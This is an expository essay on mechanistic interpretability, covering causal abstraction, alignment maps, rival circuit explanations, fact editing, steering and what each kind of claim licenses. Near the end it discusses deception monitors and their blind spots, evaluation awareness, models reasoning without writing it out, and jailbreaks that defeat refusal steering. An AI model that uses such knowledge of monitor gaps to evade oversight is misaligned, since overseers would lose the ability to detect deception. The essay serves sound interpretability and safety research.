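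However, a sparse model, like a transcoder, may do a task differently from the ordinary model that researchers want to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* addresses this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. The training requires a mixture of layers from both models to predict text well. Researchers can then change something in the sparse model and look for the corresponding effect in the ordinary one.

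## What it means to say that a circuit implements an algorithm

Knowing which components belong to a circuit is not enough to know what it computes. *Interpretability in the Wild* named 26 heads and proposed that together they find the repeated name, rule it out, and copy the other one. One could accept that these heads make up the circuit and still doubt that they carry out this algorithm.

In the small network, all eight hidden units lie causally between the inputs and the answer, so all eight belong to the circuit. This is consistent with at least two accounts of how the network works. It may compute whether each pair matches and then check whether the two results agree, or it may compute how much the objects in each pair differ and then compare the two differences.

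Geiger and colleagues point out that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we have its weights and formulas. We lack a description that people can follow, and a way to tell whether such a description captures how the network works or merely fits its outputs. They propose using causal abstraction to test this.

### Two causal models and a map between them

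A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from other variables. The small network is already a causal model. The algorithm that decides whether each pair matches is a smaller one, with inputs A1 to A4 and three further variables:

- B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise
- B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 means "same relation". Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the two models with this alignment map:

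| Variable in the algorithm | Units in the network | How to read it off |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | the same number |
| B1 ("first pair same") | h1 and h2 | 1 if h1 = h2, otherwise 0 |
| B2 ("second pair same") | h3 and h4 | 1 if h3 = h4, otherwise 0 |
| C (the answer) | Y | 1 if Y ≤ 0, otherwise 0 |

No variable in the algorithm corresponds to g1, g2, g3 or g4. These units belong to the circuit, but they only carry the influence of B1 and B2 to the answer.

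The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ maps states of the network to states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions.

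Suppose we run the network on (0, 0, 0, 0) but set h1 to 1 and h2 to 0, their values on (1, 0, 0, 0). Then g1 and g3 become 1, Y becomes 0.01, and the answer changes to "different relation". For the other route, we first translate the intervention into setting B1 to 0, since h1 and h2 now differ. The second pair still matches, so B2 is 1, and the algorithm also gives "different relation".

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With inputs of 0s and 1s, there are 256 ways to choose one input to run and one to take h1 and h2 from, and the small network gives the predicted answer for all of them. Because these swaps use only values that some input produces, they meet the matching condition of the matched interlevel experiments.

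With larger inputs, the agreement is no longer perfect. On (200, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, but Y is 0.01 and the network wrongly answers "different relation". An algorithm that gives this answer whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other would fit the network exactly, but it would be an odd explanation of how the network detects sameness. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that in such cases a simpler algorithm with a few errors may still explain more, for example because simple algorithms tend to predict better.

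*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that two models can match under all corresponding interventions without it being clear which part of the lower-level model represents which variable. The alignment map specifies this by assigning each variable its own set of units. A claim that a circuit implements an algorithm can therefore include a claim about membership, namely that h1 and h2 are the units that carry B1.

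### What connects the units to B1

The example contains two kinds of dependence. The arrow from B1 to C is causal, because B1 and C are distinct variables and setting the first changes the second. The link from h1 and h2 to B1 comes from the alignment map, which counts h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 as B1 = 0. Setting h1 to 1 and h2 to 0 is therefore already setting B1 to 0, not causing it to become 0 a moment later. Disabling g1 to g4 would break the arrow, so that B1 no longer affected the answer, but no change to the network would break the link from h1 and h2 to B1.

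The link does not seem to be a relation between parts and a whole. The units h1 and h2 are parts of the pair {h1, h2}, but B1 is a state that pair can be in, and the units are not parts of that state. Similarly, a piston is part of an engine but not part of the engine's being switched on.

Realisation fits better. A lower-level state realises a higher-level one if being in the first is enough for being in the second, though other lower-level states may also be enough. Many values of (h1, h2) realise B1 = 0, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). B1 also supervenes on the two units.

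B1 is more than a description, even though a researcher chose the rule for reading it off, because whether the rule works depends on the network. A variable defined as 1 when h1 is above zero and 0 otherwise, for example, fails the test. It is 0 both when h1 and h2 are (0, 0) and when they are (0, 1), yet on the input (0, 0, 0, 0) these two settings lead to different answers, so no algorithm could predict the answer from this variable and the second pair alone. B1 passes because all the settings that realise a given value of B1 have the same effect on the answer through the later units.

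It does not determine the rule completely. We could check whether the sum of h1 and h2 is zero instead of whether they are equal. The two rules agree in every ordinary run, because at most one of the units is then above zero. They disagree if we set h1 to 1 on (0, 1, 0, 0), where h2 is already 1. The units are then equal, so the first rule predicts "same relation", but their sum is 2, so the second predicts "different relation", which is the network's answer. The published rule is correct for states that inputs produce, but the other rule also describes what the later units respond to.

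Calling B1 "first pair same" also makes a claim about representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses this information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The pair h1 and h2 meets all three. If we set h1 to 1 on (0, 0, 0, 0), the pair indicates a mismatch that does not exist, and the network gives the corresponding wrong answer. The idle copy d carries information too, but the network does not use it.

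### Whether separate models solve the problem of interventions

If h1, h2, B1 and Y are in one causal graph, an ideal intervention on B1 with respect to Y is impossible. It must leave the other causes of Y unchanged, but changing B1 always changes h1 or h2, which are causes of Y. An ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its parts is impossible for the same reason.

Causal abstraction avoids the difficulty by keeping the levels in separate models, so no graph contains both B1 and the units that realise it. Setting B1 in the algorithm is an ideal intervention on B1 with respect to C. Setting h1 and h2 in the network is an ideal intervention on the pair with respect to Y. In this framework, the two interventions correspond.

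This solves the problem for claims about what B1 does. We can say that B1 causes the answer without asking whether the cause is really B1 or h1, and without relaxing the definition of an intervention as Woodward did. But Craver wanted to intervene on wholes to find out which parts belong to them, and for that purpose the separation only postpones the problem. No researcher sets B1 and observes how h1 responds. Researchers propose that h1 and h2 realise B1 and then check whether the proposal predicts the answers. Passing this check is good evidence only if incorrect proposals usually fail it.

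### Computational explanation as causal explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. A causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome and says what would happen if things were different. A computational explanation does this too, but the variables and arrows come from an algorithm. (Not everyone accepts this starting point. They list Piccinini among the philosophers who explicitly deny it.)

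In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that their transitions match. Putnam and John Searle later argued that such mappings are so easy to find that a very wide range of systems would implement a very wide range of computations. David Chalmers replied that implementation also requires the system to have suitable parts with the right causal relations between them, a requirement that causal abstraction makes precise.

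Their necessary condition, "no computation without abstraction", is that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a translation. A translation re-describes the system in new variables without losing information, for example by replacing h1 and h2 with their sum and difference. Trained networks usually need a translation. When researchers trained a network on the hierarchical equality task, they could not match B1 and B2 to separate sets of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the axes of the activation space.

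Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to treat the condition as sufficient too, if the translation comes from a suitable class. They test this with a circuit we can describe with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D2. We can translate this circuit into the two-step algorithm by setting B1 to D1 and B2 to 1 when D1 = D2. In ordinary runs, B2 then correctly indicates whether the second pair matches.

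Under this translation, setting B1 to 0 means setting D1 to 0 and also replacing the function that computes D2 with one that gives 1 exactly when the second pair differs. Setting D1 to 0 alone would leave the output unchanged. Every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart of this kind, so the circuit meets the condition if we allow such complicated translations. But D1 is as idle as d, so according to causal betweenness it is not a constituent of the process that produces the answer, even though the translation assigns it the role of B1.

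Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the intuition that this circuit does not really implement the two-step algorithm. They argue that causal explanation alone cannot justify the intuition, because the translated algorithm correctly predicts the result of every corresponding intervention. But the intuition is a strong reason to restrict the translations if we want to know what the parts of the circuit do. An operation that rewrites D2's function shows how to make the circuit behave like the algorithm, but it doesn't show what D1 contributed.

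### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If there is no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
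3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that every layer still contains complete information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate any variable of the algorithm from that layer, even if the network itself does not. The third means that the map can always produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires.

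The eight-unit substitute for the small network, for example, has one unit for each input of 0s and 1s whose answer is "different relation", and it never compares one pair with the other. Suppose we put a layer in front of it that copies the inputs as c1 to c4. Our map keeps c1 but replaces c2 with b, which is 1 if c1 = c2 and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, since c1 and b together determine c2.

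To set B1 on the input (0, 0, 0, 0), we take b from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), where it is 0. When we translate back, c1 is still 0, so c2 must be 1. The substitute therefore receives (0, 1, 0, 0) and outputs "different relation", which matches the algorithm. All 256 swaps succeed because the map always constructs an input with the required relation and the substitute looks up the answer for that input. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore perfect, even though the map does the comparison rather than the substitute.

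The theorem does not apply to the original small network, because its first hidden layer gives the same activations for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which violates the second assumption. The layer no longer contains x1, so no map can match it to an algorithm that stores x1 for later use. A network that discards information therefore rules out some algorithms. But Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly satisfies the assumption, at least if its numbers have unlimited precision.

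They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, comparing maps that use single neurons, linear maps that rotate the activation space, and non-linear maps in the form of reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the comparisons happen early. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. The most complex maps achieved over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

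For the name-completion task, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all the trained models, and aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate from the start of training. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did, and approached perfect accuracy only at the end of training.

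Success on a randomly initialised model is no evidence of a learned mechanism, just as with the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP with random weights. The experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. However, no map did much better than 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object of the equality task, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were too small. Accuracy on the name task was also low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

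Geiger, Harding and Icard see a benefit in the theorem because, if a suitable algorithm always exists, there is always a way to control the network in terms that people understand, and to change one variable while leaving the others alone. But they accept that the required interventions may be too complicated to find or carry out. Controlling a circuit is also a different aim from finding out how it works. With the substitute, for instance, we can use b to control the answer perfectly and still be wrong about where the comparison takes place.

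### Counting the rival explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of one network can pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

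Eighty-five circuits computed the function perfectly with everything else removed. Together they had 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit, that treated each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations.

They also started from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both passed the interchange test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map the two algorithms onto the network. So even a perfect score did not establish which algorithm the network implemented or where.

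As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

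These counts overstate the number of deep disagreements about how a network works. The circuit search tests only whether a subnetwork gives the right outputs, and it counts two subnetworks separately even if they differ by one unimportant connection. Testing more behaviour can also rule out rival explanations, as larger inputs do for a version of the small network without g3 and g4. Still, the two algorithms for "exclusive or" have different intermediate steps and both passed a causal test, so the result is not just an effect of the counting method.

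Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. They compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison is less helpful for circuit claims, because if one researcher says that a unit computes OR and another says that it computes something else, they disagree about what that component does, and we cannot simply accept both answers. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity could not single out one explanation either.

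### Restricting the map

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, and the copied inputs show why this can help. We can describe c1 and c2 by their sum and difference instead of using b, and then swap the difference. If the input is (0, 0, 1, 0) and we take the difference from (1, 0, 0, 0), the copies become (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0). The original small network would then output "same relation", which is also the algorithm's output when both pairs differ. The substitute outputs "different relation", because its unit for (0, 0, 1, 0) still responds. This linear map therefore works for the network that compares differences but not for the one that looks up answers.

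Researchers usually justify linear maps by the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode information along directions in activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that researchers have found clearly non-linear codes in small recurrent networks, but no one had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma because linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, more powerful maps may find variables that it does not use, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

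Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can join a direction in the activations that separates the inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that influences the output. Swapping values along the first direction then also moves the activations along the second.

We can build an example from the small network by adding a fifth input for the colour of the objects, either 0 or 1, and an idle unit e that copies it. The colour does not affect the network's answer. We then describe e and h1 by two new variables, u = e and v = h1 − e. This map is linear and loses no information, since h1 = u + v. Now we run the network on (0, 0, 0, 0) with colour 0, but set u to its value from a run on the same objects with colour 1. Since v stays at 0, h1 rises to 1 together with e. Swapping u, which records only the colour,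 therefore changes the answer to "different relation".

This case is harder to detect than the direction that Makelov and colleagues found, which worked by switching on a normally dormant unit. Here h1 is active in many ordinary runs, and an input of (1, 0, 0, 0) with colour 1 also gives e = 1 and h1 = 1. The matching condition therefore does not reveal the problem, even if we apply it to both units together. We can still detect the problem from ordinary runs, because changing the colour of the objects in them never changes the answer.

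*Parasite Features* reports two main experiments on language models. In the first, the researchers invented a rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "the woman" would go with "are". Pythia-1b does not follow this rule, but the researchers used a linear map to find a variable that seemed to make the subject's gender control the verb.

The second experiment concerned a plausible algorithm for addition. To add 27 and 64, it adds the ones digits, carries 1 because their sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the tens. An earlier benchmark had included this as an algorithm that language models might use. Searches using rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. Replacing the carry with the one from 18 and 11, which is 0, could then change the model's answer for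 27 and 64 from 91 to 81, as expected under the algorithm.

When the researchers then removed the two directions the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. They also found that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement the corresponding directions could be aligned. With a similar map, they could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the model is carrying a 1.

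They acknowledge that other components can compensate for an ablation, so the small loss of accuracy is not conclusive by itself. Together with the other results, though, it is good evidence that the model does not use this variable to add. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps or rotations.

Another way to restrict alignment maps is to require that they generalise to new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child uses the algorithm with B1 and B2, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If a map only works for the inputs used to find it, we learn little from it about how the system will handle others. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which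 variables found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as one that gives a price in Turkish lira when asking whether it lies between two numbers.

This is a better test than linearity alone, because it does not assume how the network encodes information. The name-completion maps that failed on new names would fail this test. But it cannot show that a variable is part of the mechanism. The map that joined colour to h1 would work equally well for objects of any size, as long as the first pair matched. Researchers also need to check that the variable makes a difference in ordinary runs, for instance by ablating it and accounting for any compensation by other components.

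### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many descriptions fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its method estimates equivalence without requiring the algorithms to be known. It alters components outside each network's circuit to produce variants that should share the original's interpretation, then measures similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. The method treats two networks as having the same interpretation if one resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other network.

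In the first test, the task was to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The researchers wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name-completion task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

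The method may save effort, since an explanation of a small model could then apply to a large one. But it has the same problem of choosing an alignment map. If the definition allows every map, every circuit implements every interpretation of the task, and comparing circuits is uninformative. For language models, researchers also have to know which components lie outside the circuit, so the method depends on the earlier judgement about which components belong to it. Two networks can also be equivalent without anyone knowing what either computes.

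### Explaining every component

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) puts a stronger requirement on explanations. It distinguishes a model's syntax (its parts and how they are connected) from its semantics (what the parts compute). The explanation of each part must agree with what that part computes, and the explanations must combine according to the wiring to explain the whole model. Each explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what its part computes, within a chosen margin of error.

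B1 meets this requirement only for some purposes. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, we can recover h1 + h2 from B1, because the sum is 0 when the pair matches and 1 when it does not, but we cannot recover which of the two units is active. With larger inputs, B1 doesn't determine the sum either, since differences of 1 and 5 both give B1 = 0. "The size of the difference within the first pair" would explain these units more faithfully, though "first pair same" is enough to explain the answers.

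The requirement would rule out the map that locates B1 in the copied inputs. Each unit in that layer copies one number, so describing the layer as comparing two numbers does not match what its units compute. Testing with swaps alone does not reveal the mismatch because it checks only the final answer.

Gauderis and colleagues prefer the explanation with the shortest description among those that are faithful enough, counting the parts, their connections and the difficulty of relating them to human concepts. This can favour a general algorithm over a lookup table, particularly when the task is large. On inputs of 0s and 1s, the difference is small, because the substitute has eight hidden units and the small network works with six, without g3 and g4. With ten possible values for each object, a table would need 1,800 entries for the inputs whose answer is "different relation", while the small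 network's eight units would be enough.

Description length cannot settle every choice, because the difficulty of understanding a part depends on who is trying to understand it. Gauderis and colleagues accept this and suggest that the measure include expectations about what people find interpretable. Their approach starts from the network and can produce candidate algorithms, which researchers can then test with causal abstraction. Using both methods would check what each component computes and what happens when someone changes it.

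## What causal claims and part-whole claims each license

A researcher who finds a circuit usually wants to use it, for example, to steer the model, remove a capacity, or assure others that nothing else in the model has the same effect. Which of these uses the circuit supports depends on how much the researcher has established about its components. The researcher might establish any of four claims, from weakest to strongest: a component affects the output; it mediates between input and output; it is a constituent of the mechanism; the listed components are all and only the constituents.

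In the small network, the 0.99 weights affect the output but are not mediators, because no input changes them. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small mediate when a researcher has knocked out the regular heads, but they are not constituents of the ordinary completion. The unit h1 is a constituent of how the small network handles (1, 0, 0, 0), but the mechanism has other constituents. For Craver and colleagues, a constituent is simply something that lies causally between input and output, so calling h1 a constituent does not claim a different kind of fact from calling it a mediator. It is still a stronger claim, because h1 must carry the input's influence in ordinary runs and not only in an experiment.

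| Claim | Evidence needed | Inferences supported | Inferences not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component affects the output | An intervention on the component changes the output | Changing it is one way to change the output under the tested conditions | The component responds to the input; the model ordinarily uses it |
| It mediates between input and output | In addition, the input changes the component, and some of the input's influence on the output passes through it | Blocking the component interferes with that influence on the tested inputs | All the influence takes this route; the component does the same in undamaged runs or on other inputs |
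| It is a constituent of the mechanism | Mediation in ordinary runs of a specified behaviour, at values the component then takes | The component's activity is part of how the model produces the behaviour | Removing it would end the behaviour; it serves only this behaviour; no other component contributes |
| The listed components are all and only the constituents | Evidence of membership for every component on the list, and of irrelevance for every component left out | Nothing else carries the input's influence; no listed component is superfluous | The components carry out a particular algorithm; the list holds for other behaviours or retrained models |

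Every claim in the table requires interventions, so a recording alone supports none of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* explains the limits of each kind of evidence with computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung is association (does A vary with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual (on this particular input, would changing A have changed B?).

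The paper's main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusals, a researcher can use them to detect refusals but cannot conclude that the layer computes the refusals. If overwriting the activations makes the model refuse, the intervention works under the tested conditions but may fail against new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A change that would have made the model refuse one prompt might have no effect on another.

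The paper also compares 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims allow a stronger reading than the method supports. In a typical case, researchers describe a patching result as "the" circuit. The estimate of half depends on assigning a rung to verbs such as "encodes", which researchers often use loosely, so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false conclusions.

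According to the paper, counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. We know that Y would have been 0 on (1, 0, 0, 0) if h1 had been 0, because we can run the network again with only that change. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had classified it as harmful, we first have to know which change to its activations would count as classifying the request that way.

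### Steering and ordinary use

If adding a vector to a model's activations makes it refuse more often, a researcher has found a way to control refusals. This doesn't show that the model uses the vector when it refuses without the intervention.

Suppose we give the small network an extra unit k that feeds into the output with a weight of 1 but has no incoming connections, so it stays at 0 unless we set it. Setting k to 2 makes the network answer "different relation" on all sixteen inputs of 0s and 1s, because 2 outweighs even the −1.98 produced when both pairs differ. We can therefore use k to force this answer, although k contributes nothing to any ordinary run.

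Recording k would expose the problem. For a vector in a language model, researchers can measure how far ordinary activations extend along it, steer only within that range, and check whether removing its ordinary contribution changes the behaviour. The subspace illusion shows that staying in range along one direction is not a sufficient safeguard. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* also recommends checking that the vector works on other kinds of text and affects only the intended behaviour, since one vector may combine several concepts.

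Steering can be useful without a full account of the mechanism. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. A model is "evaluation aware" if it distinguishes tests from real use. To learn whether a model's good behaviour in a test depends on evaluation awareness, researchers need a vector that changes this awareness and little else. They don't need to know every component involved in it.

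### Where to edit a fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to test the intuitive assumption that one should change a fact in a language model by editing the place where the model stores it. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations carry.

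Hase and colleagues selected 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They then tried to replace each fact with a false one using ROME, which edits the weights of a single MLP. ROME's inventors had chosen to edit layer 6 of GPT-J because of average results from causal tracing. Hase and colleagues tried nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

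Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left few failures to predict. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added only about 3 points even when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

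Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing involve different questions. Tracing finds where activations carry a fact in an ordinary run, while editing requires knowing where a change would alter the output. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Similarly, in the small network, we can change the answer on (1, 0, 0, 0) to "same relation" by cutting the connection from x1 to h1, from h1 to g1, or from g1 to the output. Since any of these cuts works, the success of one does not identify where the network detects the mismatch.

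This also undermines a common way of confirming that a component stores a fact, by editing the component and checking that the output changes. The edit shows that the component can affect the output, but an edit elsewhere might have worked as well. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in English and two models, the larger of which was GPT-J, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites other work which found that edits can fail when the prompt is rephrased, and that several edits may not combine as expected. A high score on the original prompt therefore doesn't show that the model has replaced one fact with another.

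### Whether deleting a circuit removes a capacity

Removing a constituent may leave most of a capacity intact. With h1 ablated, the small network still gives the right answer on 12 of the 16 inputs of 0s and 1s, failing only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. In a language model, self-repair can hide even this much damage.

To show that deleting a circuit removes a capacity, researchers have to rule out every other way the model could exercise that capacity. Patching and ablation on a chosen set of prompts could miss a second circuit that operates only on other prompts. This matters most for dangerous capacities, because people may search for a prompt that brings the capacity back.

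To remove an ability, the list of components to delete must therefore include *all* the routes, but it can also include components that aren't constituents. Setting h1, h2, h3 and h4 to zero removes the small network's ability to detect any mismatch, and also zeroing a few irrelevant units would not change that. In a language model, deleting too much can damage other abilities, but the dangerous one will still be gone. An explanation that includes irrelevant components, however, is wrong about how the model works.

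### Monitoring

A monitor raises an alarm when a model's internal activity indicates something such as deception. The simplest kind is a linear probe. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a researcher averages a three-neuron model's activations on text about cats and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The direction from zero to that point is the "cat" direction, and the probe measures how far new activations extend along it.

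A monitor only needs a reliable signal, so an association may be enough. The idle copy d would detect a mismatch in the first pair as well as h1 does. Knowing more about the mechanism doesn't necessarily produce a better detector. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to detect lies using detailed maps of a model's features have generally done no better than simpler methods.

But a constituent can be safer to monitor than a correlate. If further training cut the connection from h1 to d, a monitor on d would stop working even though the network still answered correctly. The network would lose part of its ability to detect mismatches if training silenced h1, unless it had developed another route.

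Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by dividing them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates more on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on it, though these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

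Lindsey's reason for urgency is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who already need to inspect activations cannot wait for a complete account of the mechanism.

An alarm can be useful even if the monitor covers only some kinds of deception. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. To infer from it that a model is not deceiving anyone, we would have to know a claim about everything the monitor does not measure, namely that the model cannot deceive without producing the signal.

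### Showing that nothing else contributes

Matched interlevel experiments can't support the claim that "no other part does this", because they don't test for irrelevance. Ablating the remaining components one at a time isn't enough either, since two of them may be able to replace each other. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 26 of which are in the published name circuit. The other 118 form 6,903 pairs, and there are far too many larger groups to test individually.

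A more efficient test is to hold all the listed components fixed while changing the input, as in the counterexample to matched interlevel experiments. If the output changes, the input has affected it through something not on the list. Suppose someone claims that only h1 and h3 carry information about the pairs to the second hidden layer. We hold both at 0, their values on (0, 0, 0, 0), and switch the input to (0, 1, 0, 0). Unit h2 rises to 1 and the answer changes to "different relation", so the claim is false.

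The researcher has to repeat this test with many inputs. If we switch to (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, h2 and h4 both rise to 1, their effects cancel, and the answer stays the same. Even if the output never changes for any input, the test shows only that no influence bypasses the list. Holding all of h1 to h4 fixed prevents any change of input from affecting the answer, but g1 to g4 are further along the same routes and may also be constituents. A full list of constituents requires a similar test at each later stage.

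In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu (2015) points out that philosophers had required explanations to include all the relevant features of a mechanism without specifying how to show that they do. He proposes simulating the mechanism with a mathematical model to see whether the known components, with their parameters, are sufficient for the phenomenon. On inputs of 0s and 1s, a simulation of the small network without g3 and g4 gives the right answers but some wrong values of Y, which shows that something is missing. Even if a simulation passed this test, it would not identify the components uniquely, as the eight-unit substitute shows.

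A recent dispute about individual neurons raises the same difficulty. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire examined 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. In another model, a neuron that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars had seemed arbitrary, but he found that it responded to pointed objects in general. Nanda replied that it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to seize power when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately far-fetched, but a correct description of a neuron's main role does not rule out its having a different role in combination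 with other neurons.

### How much detail an explanation needs

A complete list of constituents is not the same as a complete explanation. Craver denies that more detail always improves an explanation, a view critics had accused mechanists of holding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he thinks an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave details out.

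Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan argue that completeness depends on the contrast we want to explain. We rarely ask only why P happened. We ask why P happened rather than some alternative, P*. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, describe a procedure that Krickel had developed with Kohár from this idea:

1. Identify the mechanism for P, with all its constituents.
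2. Identify the possible mechanisms for P*.
3. Find the one among them that is most similar to the mechanism for P.
4. List the differences between these two that all the mechanisms for P* share.

For example, a neuroscientist may ask why a neuron's action potential peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher. Each higher peak might have its own mechanism, so the explanation should cite only what distinguishes the actual mechanism from all of these alternative mechanisms.

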